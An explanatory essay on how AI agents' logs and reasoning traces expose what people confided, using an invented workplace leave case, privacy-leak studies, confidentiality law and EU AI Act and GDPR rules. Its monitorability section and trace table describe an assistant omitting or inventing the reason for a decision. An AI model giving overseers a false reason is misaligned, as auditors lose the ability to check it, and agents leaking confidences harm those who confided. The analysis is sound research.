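# When an AI's decision records expose people who confided in it

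## How a confidence gets into the record of a decision

Organisations have begun to let AI agents, which are software systems that carry out tasks in several steps, make or prepare decisions about people. The large language models inside these agents, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, already play a part in decisions in health care, finance, employment and public services, as Ojewale and Suresh note in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026). The organisation keeps a record of how the agent reached a decision so that someone can check it later. That record may contain something another person told the AI in confidence, and whoever checks the decision will then read it.

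In an invented example, an engineering firm has one AI assistant for all its staff. Priya, an engineer, tells the assistant that she is having cancer treatment, so that it can move her site visits, and asks it to tell nobody. Some weeks later, her colleague Tom applies for three months' leave to care for his father. The firm lets the assistant decide such requests, and it refuses this one. The assistant records in its log that it refused because Priya, the only other qualified engineer, is having cancer treatment and may be too ill to cover for him. Tom wants to know why he cannot go, and an auditor wants to know whether the refusal was fair, but Priya wants her treatment kept private. Tom is the subject of the decision. Priya is the confider, meaning someone who tells an AI something expecting it to go no further, and who is not the subject of the decision under review.

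### What the log holds

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. A language model plans a step, the software around it carries that step out with a tool such as a calendar or a staff database, and the result goes back to the model, which then plans the next one.

The full stored record of one run is the transcript. It holds the messages, the tool calls and their results, and often the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer and which the user may not see. Logs can also include timestamps, error codes and the scores from earlier tests, according to Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. For Tom's request, a shortened transcript might look like this:

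| Time | Event | Stored content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 09:14:02 | Request | Tom: leave from 1 February to 30 April, to care for father |
| 09:14:05 | Staff database, result | Engineers qualified for the site: Tom, Priya. Minimum on duty: one |
| 09:14:06 | Memory, result | Priya, 12 October: cancer treatment until May. Wants nobody told |
| 09:14:09 | Reasoning trace | With Tom away, only Priya could run the site. She is in cancer treatment until May, so I can't count on her. This is private, so leave it out of the reply. Refuse. |
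| 09:14:11 | Decision | Refused. Code: minimum cover |
| 09:14:12 | Message to Tom | We cannot cover your post on those dates |

The message to Tom is discreet, but Priya's illness appears twice in the log, once where the software fetched it from memory and once in the reasoning trace. Deleting the trace would still leave the first copy a few lines up. This repetition is typical. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found that models copy private data into their traces even when instructed to leave it out.

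An audit trail is the set of records an organisation keeps so that someone can later check what a system decided and why. It need not contain transcripts. NIST, the US standards institute, defines an *audit log* in its glossary as just "a chronological record of system activities". Ojewale and Suresh want a ledger that also shows any tampering and covers model versions, approvals and waivers. Even that ledger could record that the assistant applied the minimum-cover rule at 09:14 and refused, without mentioning Priya. She appears in the record once the firm uses whole transcripts as its audit trail.

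The invented entry would be more useful if the table also showed whether the assistant had permission to use a remark about Priya's health to decide somebody else's leave. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and compares logging systems partly by whether they record permissions alongside inputs, results and reasoning.

### Three routes into the log

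Priya typed her news into a system that Tom also uses. Vendors already sell shared agents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced one that joins channels in Slack, a workplace chat program. Any member of a channel can give it a task, and it remembers relevant information from the channels it joins. According to Anthropic's *Tag Claude in Slack*, something a colleague mentions on Monday is still available to it on Thursday.

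How far such a remark can spread depends on how the vendor divides the agent's memory. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* promises that what the agent learns in a private channel never appears in the wider workspace. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes agents that keep a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT but one memory per channel in Slack. Under OpenAI's settings, memory would not have carried Priya's remark from her own ChatGPT session to Tom's request, but it could have carried it from a Slack channel they share. The invented firm keeps a single memory for everyone, which is the riskiest arrangement.

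*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a research group whose agent learns one member's methods for crystallography experiments and writes them into a shared "playbook". When another member asks what the group is doing, the agent's summary reveals the first member's unpublished work. The paper attributes this leak to the agent's design, because the agent stores whatever improves its performance and has no way to mark what is sensitive to whom. The scenario is hypothetical, but in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) found similar failures across 58 studies, among them shared voice assistants that could reveal one user's sensitive disclosure to the next person who asked.

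A confidence can also arrive through a user who talks about someone absent. Suppose Priya tells only her manager about her illness, and the manager explains to the assistant why she cannot travel when asking for a new rota. The manager is then the confider, although the illness is Priya's, and Priya may not know that the conversation took place. This must be common, since it is hard to discuss a relationship without discussing another person, and *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that 21 per cent of the ChatGPT users surveyed had discussed personal relationships with it. Researchers have paid less attention to people in Priya's position than to those who deal with an assistant directly. Of the 123 roles that Chen and colleagues counted for people other than the main user, 100 belonged to people who dealt with an assistant or its messages directly, and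 only eight to people who were involved through somebody else's information.

An agent can also pick up a confidence without being told, when a tool fetches it from mail, files or a calendar. While looking for staff cover, the assistant might open Priya's calendar and find a hospital appointment every third Tuesday. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, identifies this risk in its *Tech futures* report on agents as unintended use or inference of "special category" data, the legal class that includes health data. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) counts it as a failure in its own right when an agent retrieves, keeps or carries forward more than the task requires, even if the task is legitimate.

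Confidentiality labels do not always stop an AI tool from reading an email. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reported that in January 2026 Microsoft identified a bug that let its Copilot assistant read emails labelled confidential in users' Sent and Drafts folders. Copilot summarised them despite the organisations' rules against data loss, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026). Microsoft's statement, which WFMD published, described the emails as ones the user had written, but a sent reply usually includes the other person's message underneath, so the bug could expose that person's words too. This was a malfunction, but an agent that reads a mailbox with permission will produce the same kind of log entry when every control is working.

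For *Who are you?* (2026), researchers built an AI imitation of a team member from that person's message archive. The archive involved 2,949 other people who had not explicitly consented, and it contained confidences from close friends, some of whom had since died. The researchers removed other people's names, though they note that this can limit how much useful information the system recalls. They propose building consent controls into messaging platforms, which could notify the other party and honour a refusal for a given conversation. In workplaces, however, The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes growing pressure on staff to communicate in a form that AI can harvest.

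### Why overseers want the reasoning

An auditor can learn very little from the outcome of Tom's request, because a real shortage of engineers, a misread rule and a prejudice against men who take time off to care for a parent would all produce the same polite refusal. Wang and colleagues make the general point that logs record intermediate decisions which final outputs often do not show. People who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour have a further reason to read the trace, because intent often appears there before it shows in any outward action, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026).

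In Tom's case, the confidence about Priya's illness explains the decision. Without it, an auditor sees two qualified engineers, a rule that requires one, and a refusal that makes no sense. Removing her illness from the record would therefore hide the firm's best defence. It would also hide the firm's worst mistake, because the trace shows that the assistant assumed Priya could not cover and never asked her.

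Wang and colleagues warn that detailed logs do not necessarily provide enough evidence for a conclusion. A model may also write down a tidy reason that had little to do with its answer. Auditors still want the trace, because without it they would usually have to guess.

### Who may read it

Six kinds of reader may open the log: staff of the operator (the organisation that runs the agent, here Tom's firm), the AI's vendor, an auditor, the person the decision is about, a regulator and a court.

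The operator's staff need the least effort to find what someone confided. OpenAI offers administrators traces of every run of every workspace agent. A user can lock a chat with a PIN, but authorised staff can still retrieve the messages from the logs, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*. Microsoft copies Copilot prompts and answers into a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, which compliance staff can search. If the firm keeps messages for 30 days and Priya deletes hers on day 10, compliance staff can still find it until some days after day 30, and a legal hold suspends the deletion. Anthropic's help pages say that administrators of Claude Tag can view, edit and delete its memory, so they could remove Priya's remark as well as read it. Having this access does not prove that anyone uses it. Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, knew of no employer shown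 to have disciplined someone for what they typed into a workplace AI tool.

Vendors normally see less, but their systems hold copies. OpenAI keeps data for up to 30 days after a deletion request, and its support staff may review details of a customer's workspace if the account owner agrees. Customers can also pass logs to other companies, such as Relativity, which supplies software for finding evidence in lawsuits and can take in the conversation messages themselves.

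Everyone else is outside the system and has to ask for the log. The auditor wants to check whether the refusal was fair, and perhaps compare it with a hundred others. Tom wants to know the reasons for the decision about him. A regulator may want to know whether the firm should have used health data at all, and the ICO holds organisations responsible for what their agents do with personal information. A court may order disclosure of the log in a lawsuit over something else. At a webinar reported by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Snap lawyer Justin Webb said that companies that generate logs of how autonomous systems make decisions have to consider whether an opponent in litigation can demand them.

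### What makes it a confidence in law

Priya asked for secrecy, but a request alone does not create a legal duty. The leading English test comes from a quarrel over a moped. A designer named Coco had shown a company his plans for an engine, the two sides fell out before signing any contract, and the company brought out a moped of its own. The judge, Megarry (1969), in *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd*, held that a claim for breach of confidence without a contract normally needs three things:

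- The information has "the necessary quality of confidence about it", so it is not already public knowledge.
- The person who gave it did so in circumstances that import an obligation of confidence.
- The recipient used it without authority, to the detriment of the person who gave it.

Coco failed to get his injunction, largely because he had not shown that his ideas were new to the moped trade. The House of Lords, the UK Supreme Court, and courts in Australia and Canada have since endorsed the test from his case, according to Farrer & Co's *Information Matters*.

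Priya's illness satisfies the first requirement unless the whole office already knows about it, and it is far from the "trivial tittle-tattle" that Megarry thought unworthy of protection. The second requirement is harder to apply because no human received her message. Megarry proposed asking whether a reasonable man in the recipient's position would have realised that the speaker was, on reasonable grounds, giving the information in confidence. If a court treats the firm as the recipient, her express request, saved in the firm's own memory store, is strong evidence that it should have realised this. The firm might answer that it had warned staff about logging, so she had no reasonable grounds to expect secrecy. But a warning that a few administrators may read the logs does not amount to permission to tell Tom.

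The third requirement covers use, which is wider than disclosure. Refusing Tom's leave because of Priya's illness might count as unauthorised use even if nobody ever opened the log, though she would still have to show detriment. Megarry left open whether the detriment must fall on the person who gave the information. His example was information that flatters that person but gravely injures a relation or friend. The manager who explained Priya's absence is in much the same position, because any harm from a leak would fall on Priya.

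### Contextual integrity

The law of confidence focuses on what passed between a speaker and a recipient. An agent's log carries that information further, from a memory store to a decision, then to an auditor and perhaps to a court. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004), offers a way to judge each transfer: people respect privacy when they gather and share information in ways that suit the setting it came from and follow that setting's norms for passing it on. *Privacy in Context* (Nissenbaum 2010) rejects the idea that privacy is a right to control information or keep it restricted, and argues that people mostly care that it "flows appropriately". Nissenbaum (2007) points out that the confidentiality rules of medicine and law are older examples of such norms.

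The theory describes a flow of information by five features: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it is shared. A change in one of them can turn a proper flow into a violation. Priya told a scheduling assistant about her treatment so that it could move her site visits, on the condition that it told nobody. If the same fact goes to Tom, the recipient is new and the condition is broken. An auditor is also a new recipient, but an auditor bound to secrecy resembles the people whose jobs already involve reading confidential files. Many workplaces would accept that flow if the auditor needed the information and repeated none of it.

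The theory's weakness is that it depends on settled norms, and offices have hardly had time to form any about a shared assistant. Surveys help only partly. Participants in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* disagreed, on average, that their chats would stay private, yet many had discussed their health or money with ChatGPT. This is better evidence of resignation than of the acceptance an employer could see in it, since the participants also worried about misuse and were unwilling to give chatbots access to their email in return for better service. At work, employees seldom have that choice, because the employer connects the mailbox.

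A privacy notice would not have settled the matter for Priya either. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that notice and consent fail because people cannot understand all the facts relevant to the choice when they agree. When Priya asked for her site visits to be moved, Tom had not yet applied for leave.

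## What reasoning traces reveal, and whether models can be taught discretion

In the invented transcript, the assistant leaves Priya's illness out of its message to Tom but states it in its reasoning trace. Real models do much the same. Green and colleagues tested 13 of them in June 2025. They chose only open models, which anyone can download and run, partly because vendors of closed models often withhold the raw trace.

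For their main test, the researchers used 20 invented people, each with 26 items of personal data such as name, age and health conditions, and eight situations, such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment. In each trial, a model received one person's whole profile, a situation and a question about one item. For example, it might have to decide whether to give a restaurant the person's age. A doctor needs a patient's age but a restaurant does not, so the researchers scored the models both on sharing data when appropriate and on withholding it otherwise. In a second test, the models worked as agents on simulated shopping, discussion and programming websites, taking up to ten actions per task.

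The instructions in the main test told the models to keep personal data out of the trace too, by writing a placeholder wherever an age or address would otherwise appear. Eight of the models were reasoning models, trained to write a trace before answering. Seven of those eight used a placeholder in about 1 per cent of their traces or fewer, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, in about 5 per cent. Depending on the model, between 19 and 78 per cent of traces contained at least one item of private data. The lowest and highest figures came from two versions of the same model, s1, so training choices seem to matter a good deal.

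### Why private data ends up in the trace

To find the cause, the researchers read 100 leaking traces. In about three-quarters of the leaks, the model simply recalled the private detail. For example, when a model had to decide whether to share someone's age with a restaurant, it first wrote that the person was 34 and only then considered whether the restaurant needed to know. Green and colleagues compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant.

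A language model generates each piece of text from the text before it, so a fact in the trace is easy to use in the next step. Tom's request would probably produce the same result, even though nobody asked about Priya's health, because the memory tool had just supplied that information and the decision depended on it.

Leaks in the answers had other causes. In about 40 per cent of the leaking answers the researchers read, the model had misjudged what the situation called for, and in 11 per cent it shared the data simply because someone asked. A remedy for one kind of leak may therefore not prevent the other.

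Longer reasoning made the models' answers more discreet but put private data in more of their traces. The researchers made three of the models reason for longer by inserting a word such as "Wait" whenever a model tried to close its trace. As the traces grew from 175 to 1,050 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the privacy score of the answers rose by about 10 points, while the share of traces using private data rose by about 12. Green and colleagues think that the forced pauses led the models to reconsider earlier decisions to share. The models became more cautious about everything, including data that they should have shared, and went over the private data again in the process. Longer reasoning would therefore give Priya some added protection from Tom, but somewhat less from anyone who reads the log.

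The researchers also let the model finish reasoning, replaced every private item in the trace with a placeholder, and then had the model write its answer with the cleaned trace in place of the original. On average, the answers became 3 points more private and 8 points less useful. Answers from QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 became no more private, because those models took the data from the original profile instead of the trace. Filtering the log after the decision could not affect the answer, but it has other problems.

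Hiding the trace from users does not solve the problem either, because the reasoning appeared in the answer in 5 to 6 per cent of cases.

### Newer models and other people's records

*Leaky Thoughts* tested models that are now old, using data that belonged to the user the model was serving. A newer test, in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026), comes closer to Priya's case. It gave models the records of a logged-in user and two other people, all invented. The models played a company's HR assistant, a hospital's patient portal and three similar roles. Their instructions forbade them to give the user anyone else's data, even in part or in summary, and the user then tried to get it.

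Four model families in the test could reason before answering. Depending on the model, between 3 and 49 per cent of complete replies contained protected data only in the reasoning. An instruction not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference for any of them, so the 2025 finding still holds.

The choice of model made far more difference than the instruction. Gemma 4 31B exposed protected records in 3 per cent of replies, counting trace and answer together. Olmo 3.1 32B Think, a model of about the same size, exposed them in 50 per cent, even though its answers rarely leaked. But when the user asked for something that Gemma 4 had to work out from the record, such as the age difference between two people, its reasoning restated the record in more than 60 per cent of cases. Similarly, an assistant deciding on Tom's leave has to work out from Priya's record whether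 she could cover.

Most of these rates come from users trying to extract data from models with no filter or access control, so they do not show what would happen in an ordinary office. A smaller model, Olmo 3 7B Think, also copied protected records into up to 32 per cent of its replies to questions that had nothing to do with personal data. The trace can also become a source for later answers if the software keeps it in the conversation. After Otroshi Shahreza removed the other person's record, the same model still repeated part of it from its earlier reasoning in 8 of 57 conversations.

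Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes the answers themselves more discreet. *Loose Lips* (2026) studied agents that talk to each other while holding memories about their users. The reasoning versions of the Qwen models mostly leaked more than the ordinary versions, and no model combined thorough work with low leakage. However, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that prompting models to reason about which disclosures fit the context, in Nissenbaum's sense, reduced leaks in their answers but also made them somewhat less helpful. The content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. Either way, a model that weighs whether to disclose Priya's illness will usually name it in the trace.

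### Conclusions that nobody typed in

In those tests, the private fact was already in the text the model received. An agent with several tools can also infer private facts. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant for a weekly expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, the calendar has a matching lunch, the contacts list identifies the guest as a recruiter at a competitor, and the search history includes "non-compete validity". The assistant infers that the employee may be looking for another job and includes this in the report, which goes to the employee's manager.

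The researchers built 1,000 synthetic tasks in which a secret could be inferred only by combining two to five tool results. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98 per cent of the tasks on average and disclosed the secret in 88.6 per cent. The disclosure rate rose from 79 per cent for secrets split between two tools to 93 per cent for secrets split among five.

Qiao and colleagues then switched on reasoning for four of the models and read their traces as well as their answers. Across 4,000 runs, the secret appeared in both the trace and the answer in 2,855, only in the answer in 402, and in neither in 303. In the remaining 440 (11 per cent), it appeared only in the trace, so a check of the answers alone would have missed it.

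The high rates partly reflect the design. Each task required the agent to use every tool result that held a fragment of the secret, and the researchers warn that their figures do not estimate how often such leaks happen in real use. Similar leaks could still plausibly happen in an office. Suppose Priya had told nobody about her illness. The assistant might see a calendar entry every third Tuesday, taxi receipts from a hospital and a question about sick pay, and write "probably in cancer treatment" in its trace. No single entry would seem worth removing from the log, yet the trace would be the first document in the firm to mention cancer. The assistant could also make the same guess about an employee with similar records who was taking her mother to the hospital.

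With reasoning on, the most effective of three privacy prompts cut the average leakage in answers from 81 to 70 per cent. Qiao and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen3-32B, to prefer safe answers over flawed ones, which cut its leakage from 78 to 65 per cent on a separate set of tasks with reasoning off. *InferPriv* (2026) found that recipients could infer far more private information from assistants' replies than the replies disclosed directly, and that privacy prompts reduced this but did not eliminate it.

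### Training models to follow instructions while they reason

If models ignore instructions about their traces, developers could train them to obey. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, tried this. Puerto had also worked on *Leaky Thoughts*. The group suspected that the leaks were a symptom of a general weakness, because models follow instructions about their answers much better than instructions about their reasoning. They therefore left privacy out of the training altogether and taught the general skill:

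1. They collected the traces and answers that DeepSeek-R1 had produced for school maths problems.
2. Another model rewrote each trace to follow a randomly chosen instruction about its format, style or type of reasoning. One instruction might ask for bullet points, and another for the voice of Albert Einstein.
3. They trained six fairly small models on 1,000 of these examples, each made up of the problem with its instruction, the rewritten trace and the correct answer. Larger sets of 2,000 and 3,000 examples added instructions about the answer.
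4. The versions that followed instructions best in the trace had become worse at following them in the answer. The researchers therefore kept two sets of adjustments for each model. The software loads one while the model writes its trace and swaps it for the other when the answer begins.

They then ran two privacy tests. In the first, the model may reveal a piece of information only to a user with the right password, and it must keep both the password and the information out of its trace. In the second, it must reply to users' messages without repeating the private details in them, in either the trace or the answer. Privacy scores rose by an average of about 22 points in the first test and 23 in the second. Qwen 3 14B gained the most, rising from 41 to 93 out of 100 on the password test. The smallest model, Qwen 3 1.7B, fell from 42 to 23 on the same test, perhaps because a model that small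 handles the swap poorly.

The averages hide a loss that would matter to Priya. The table shows each model's privacy scores from the second test, where 100 means no leaks, and the percentage of problems it solved in a separate maths test.

| Model | Privacy of trace, before and after | Privacy of answer, before and after | Maths, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 19 → 42 | 51 → 44 | 28 → 15 |
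| Qwen 3 4B | 14 → 61 | 78 → 74 | 41 → 22 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 20 → 54 | 85 → 77 | 41 → 23 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 18 → 86 | 95 → 90 | 45 → 28 |
| Phi 4 3.8B | 17 → 73 | 64 → 75 | 35 → 20 |
| Phi 4 14B | 0 → 72 | 97 → 82 | 41 → 26 |

All six models leaked much less in the trace, but five of them leaked more in the answer. That could leave Priya worse off, because the answer goes to Tom, while at least some readers of the trace will have a duty to keep her secret.

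All six models also became much worse at maths. Puerto and colleagues suspect that their small training set explains part of this, and they point to earlier research that found a conflict between following instructions and reasoning well. On the password test, however, four of the six became more useful after training. The researchers also tried the placeholder method from *Leaky Thoughts* on that test, using a complete list of the secrets to remove. For Qwen 3 14B, this method achieved perfect privacy but cut usefulness from 73 to 65 per cent, whereas training raised usefulness to 83 per cent. Training also has a practical advantage, because no office has a complete list of its employees' secrets.

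However, instruction-following has limits as a safeguard. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* that leading closed models which refused to state a secret could still reveal it through subtle patterns in ordinary replies, and that stronger instruction-following made the leakage worse.

### What overseers lose

The details in a trace that endanger Priya are also the ones overseers want. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that the opportunity to spot an AI system's intent to misbehave by reading its traces may be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' limited control over their reasoning as reassuring, whereas Puerto and colleagues had set out to fix it.

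Greater control over written reasoning can make it less informative to overseers. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) both give reasons to expect monitoring to get harder. Puerto and colleagues accept that training can carry this risk. They chose a form of training they thought would avoid it, and leave open how much pressure a trace can take before it stops being useful to a monitor.

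Tom's firm could suffer this loss even if its assistant never misbehaves. An assistant that learns to leave Priya's illness out of its trace may also leave out the true reason for refusing Tom. How much that hurts an auditor depends on what the trace contains instead. Here are four versions of the invented trace:

| Kind of trace | Text | What an auditor could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Priya is in cancer treatment until May, so I can't count on her. Refuse. | Check the reason, and see that the assistant never asked Priya |
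| Marked omission | Priya may be unable to cover. Reason confidential, see memory entry of 12 October. Refuse. | See that the assistant never asked Priya, and have someone with permission check the entry |
| Silent omission | Two engineers qualify and the rule requires one. Refuse. | Notice that the reasoning does not support the refusal, without learning why |
| False reason | Priya has booked leave in March. Refuse. | Accept it, or find the error by checking the leave calendar |

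The marked omission keeps the illness from most readers but still exposes the assistant's unchecked assumption about Priya. With the silent omission, the auditor would probably conclude that the assistant had misread the rule, and the firm might waste time correcting a rule that worked. Clinicians may feel a milder form of the same temptation and write vaguer notes when they expect patients to read them.

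The false reason is the most damaging because it looks complete, so an auditor who sees a booked holiday has little cause to investigate further. If the firm passes the explanation on to Tom, he will argue against it without knowing it is false, and may resent Priya for a holiday she never booked.

Privacy tests do not always distinguish these traces. Puerto and colleagues counted a leak when the secret's own words appeared in the text, so a marked omission, a silent one and an invented excuse could all earn a perfect score. Green and colleagues counted placeholders, a simple kind of marked omission, and found very few. Training might well produce more. To find out, a firm would have to count the markers as well as the leaks, and check whether the reasons left in the trace were true.

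A marker can also give away the secret it protects. When Otroshi Shahreza's simulated users asked Qwen3 32B, with reasoning on, whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, it refused to tell them in 75 per cent of cases where the person had one and only 25 per cent where the person did not. For most people without a diagnosis, the model simply answered "no", so a refusal was a strong hint that the person had one. An assistant that wrote "reason confidential" only about illness would reveal the illness in the same way. It would protect Priya better by using those words for every colleague who might be away, including the one who has booked a fortnight's holiday in Spain.

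## What the law requires to be logged, and for how long

Suppose the firm in the invented example is in the EU, so that both the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can apply to it. The firm could choose a model that writes less about Priya, but it may still have to log something. From December 2027, the AI Act will require "high-risk" AI systems to record events as they run, and the organisations responsible must normally keep those records for at least six months. The GDPR already limits what the firm may store about Priya and for how long. A common complaint is that one law forces the firm to store Priya's secret and the other forces it to delete it. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, sees some tension between the two laws and notes that the AI Act regulates product safety, whereas the GDPR protects fundamental rights.

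### Whether a leave decision is high-risk

The logging rules apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and its employment entry includes systems intended to make decisions "affecting terms of work-related relationships". The entry does not mention leave, so the firm could argue that a refusal does not change Tom's terms. The better reading is probably that a decision about three months away from work, perhaps without pay, does affect his terms, since recital 57 justifies the employment entry by the effect on workers' livelihoods and rights. No court has ruled on this because the rules do not apply yet.

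The amended Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they only prepare an assessment (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An assistant that gathered the rota and the staffing rule for a manager might qualify, but this one refused Tom by itself.

The exemption also never covers a system that profiles people, which in the GDPR means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as health or performance at work. The assistant seems to have profiled Priya when it predicted from her treatment that she could not run the site. Article 6(3) does not require the person profiled to be the person the decision is about. The assistant's use of what Priya confided could therefore make the system high-risk.

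The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a vendor sold the firm a general office assistant and the firm used it for decisions about employee leave, Article 25 may make the firm the provider as well. The firm would then have to ensure that the software can produce a proper log. The vendor must normally help with documents and technical access. It is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so the firm could be required to redesign software that it cannot change.

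Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the logging rules for Annex III uses, including employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that need safety approval under other EU laws, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives both new dates.

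If the assistant refuses Tom before December 2027, the AI Act does not require the firm to log anything. The firm will still want some record, because the GDPR requires it to show that it handled personal data lawfully.

### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 is short, and its three paragraphs do different jobs:

1. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its life. Notes that a manager types up afterwards would not be enough.
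2. The log must capture events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, the provider's monitoring once the system is on the market, and the deployer's monitoring in daily use. The level of traceability must suit the system's intended purpose.
3. Certain biometric systems, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a database, must record at least the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

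The detailed list in the third paragraph does not apply to a leave assistant, but it shows how little content the legislators required even for face recognition. The list has no field for the system's reasoning, and it covers input data only when the search finds a match, so the log need not include a passer-by whose face matched nobody.

Article 12 does not mention prompts, transcripts or reasoning traces, and it does not define "event". But the "risk" in its second paragraph includes risks to fundamental rights, so the log should probably show that the assistant used a colleague's health data to refuse somebody leave, which it can do without naming the illness.

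A bare string of codes may not be enough either. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. A free-text trace is one way to make a log intelligible, and the Act does not forbid it, but the firm could not truthfully tell Priya that the Act required one.

### Six months, with an exception

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers. Under both articles, the six months apply unless EU or national law, in particular "Union law on the protection of personal data", provides otherwise.

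Neither article sets a maximum retention period. The ten-year period in Article 18 applies to the provider's technical documentation, such as the papers on its quality controls, not to records of individual decisions. Banks and other financial institutions keep their logs as part of the documents that financial services law already requires.

The six-month retention period also applies only to the event log, not to everything the assistant stores. A firm that deletes chat messages after 30 days does not have to start keeping them for six months just because the assistant has become high-risk. It must still check that the events it is required to record are kept elsewhere, which they will not be if the chat history is its only log.

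### What the GDPR gives Priya

The GDPR puts most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which here is the firm. Under Article 5, the firm must collect data for specified purposes and not reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. It may hold only the data it needs (data minimisation), and may keep them in identifiable form only as long as it needs them (storage limitation). Article 25 requires the firm to build these limits into its systems, with default settings that restrict how much data it collects, how long it stores them and who can open them. Software that by default saves every transcript in full, with no end date, and lets any administrator read it does the opposite of what Article 25 requires.

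Minimisation starts before anything reaches the log. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, applied this principle to collecting web pages for AI training. Its consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), recommends filters that exclude whole categories of data, followed by pseudonymisation (replacing identifying details with codes) or similar measures for what gets through. The same order suits a log, so the firm should first decide which fields the software writes, then redact any sensitive details that still get through.

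Article 9 gives information about Priya's illness extra protection by prohibiting the use of health data unless one of its listed conditions applies. The firm also needs a legal basis under Article 6, as it does for all personal data. For moving her site visits, it can probably rely on the Article 9 condition for duties under employment law, since employers have legal duties towards workers who are ill. Relying on her consent would be harder to justify, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Neither condition clearly covers using her health data to refuse Tom's leave.

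A duty to keep logs can supply the ordinary legal basis for processing personal data, but it does not by itself lift the ban on processing health data. The AI Act allows providers to use sensitive data to detect bias if they meet strict conditions, such as deleting the data afterwards, but it includes no similar permission for routine logs.

If Priya's manager told the assistant, Article 14 applies because the data did not come from Priya. The firm must normally tell her within a month what kind of data it holds, why, and where it got them. The EDPB accepts in its scraping guidelines that a company may not have to inform people individually if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but a firm that has Priya's work email address can hardly claim either.

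The duty to give notice can also hurt a confider. Suppose an employee asks the AI assistant for a week off because her brother has gone into rehab. If the firm stores this and notifies the brother, it reveals that his sister told her employer. Article 14 makes an exception for data that must stay confidential under a legal duty of professional secrecy. This covers a company doctor, but probably not an AI assistant that promised discretion. The firm might instead rely on another exception, for cases where notice would seriously impair the purpose of handling the data. It would do better to record only "family emergency" and store nothing about the brother.

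Article 17 lets Priya demand erasure if the firm no longer needs the data, if she withdraws the consent it relied on, or if it used the data unlawfully. Exceptions include data the firm must keep to meet a legal obligation and data it needs for legal claims.

### Keep or delete

People who complain that the laws contradict each other overlook these exceptions, but the exceptions appear to be circular. The AI Act's six-month retention requirement applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply when a legal obligation, such as that requirement, means the data must be kept.

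Article 17 protects data from erasure only to the extent that the obligation makes keeping them necessary. Article 12 requires the firm to be able to trace how the assistant came to refuse Tom. To do that, the firm needs the time, the rule, the result and the fact that the assistant relied on an assumption about a colleague, and it can keep these for six months even if Priya objects. The firm does not need her diagnosis, so the exception does not cover it, and the firm may have to remove it on the first day if she asks.

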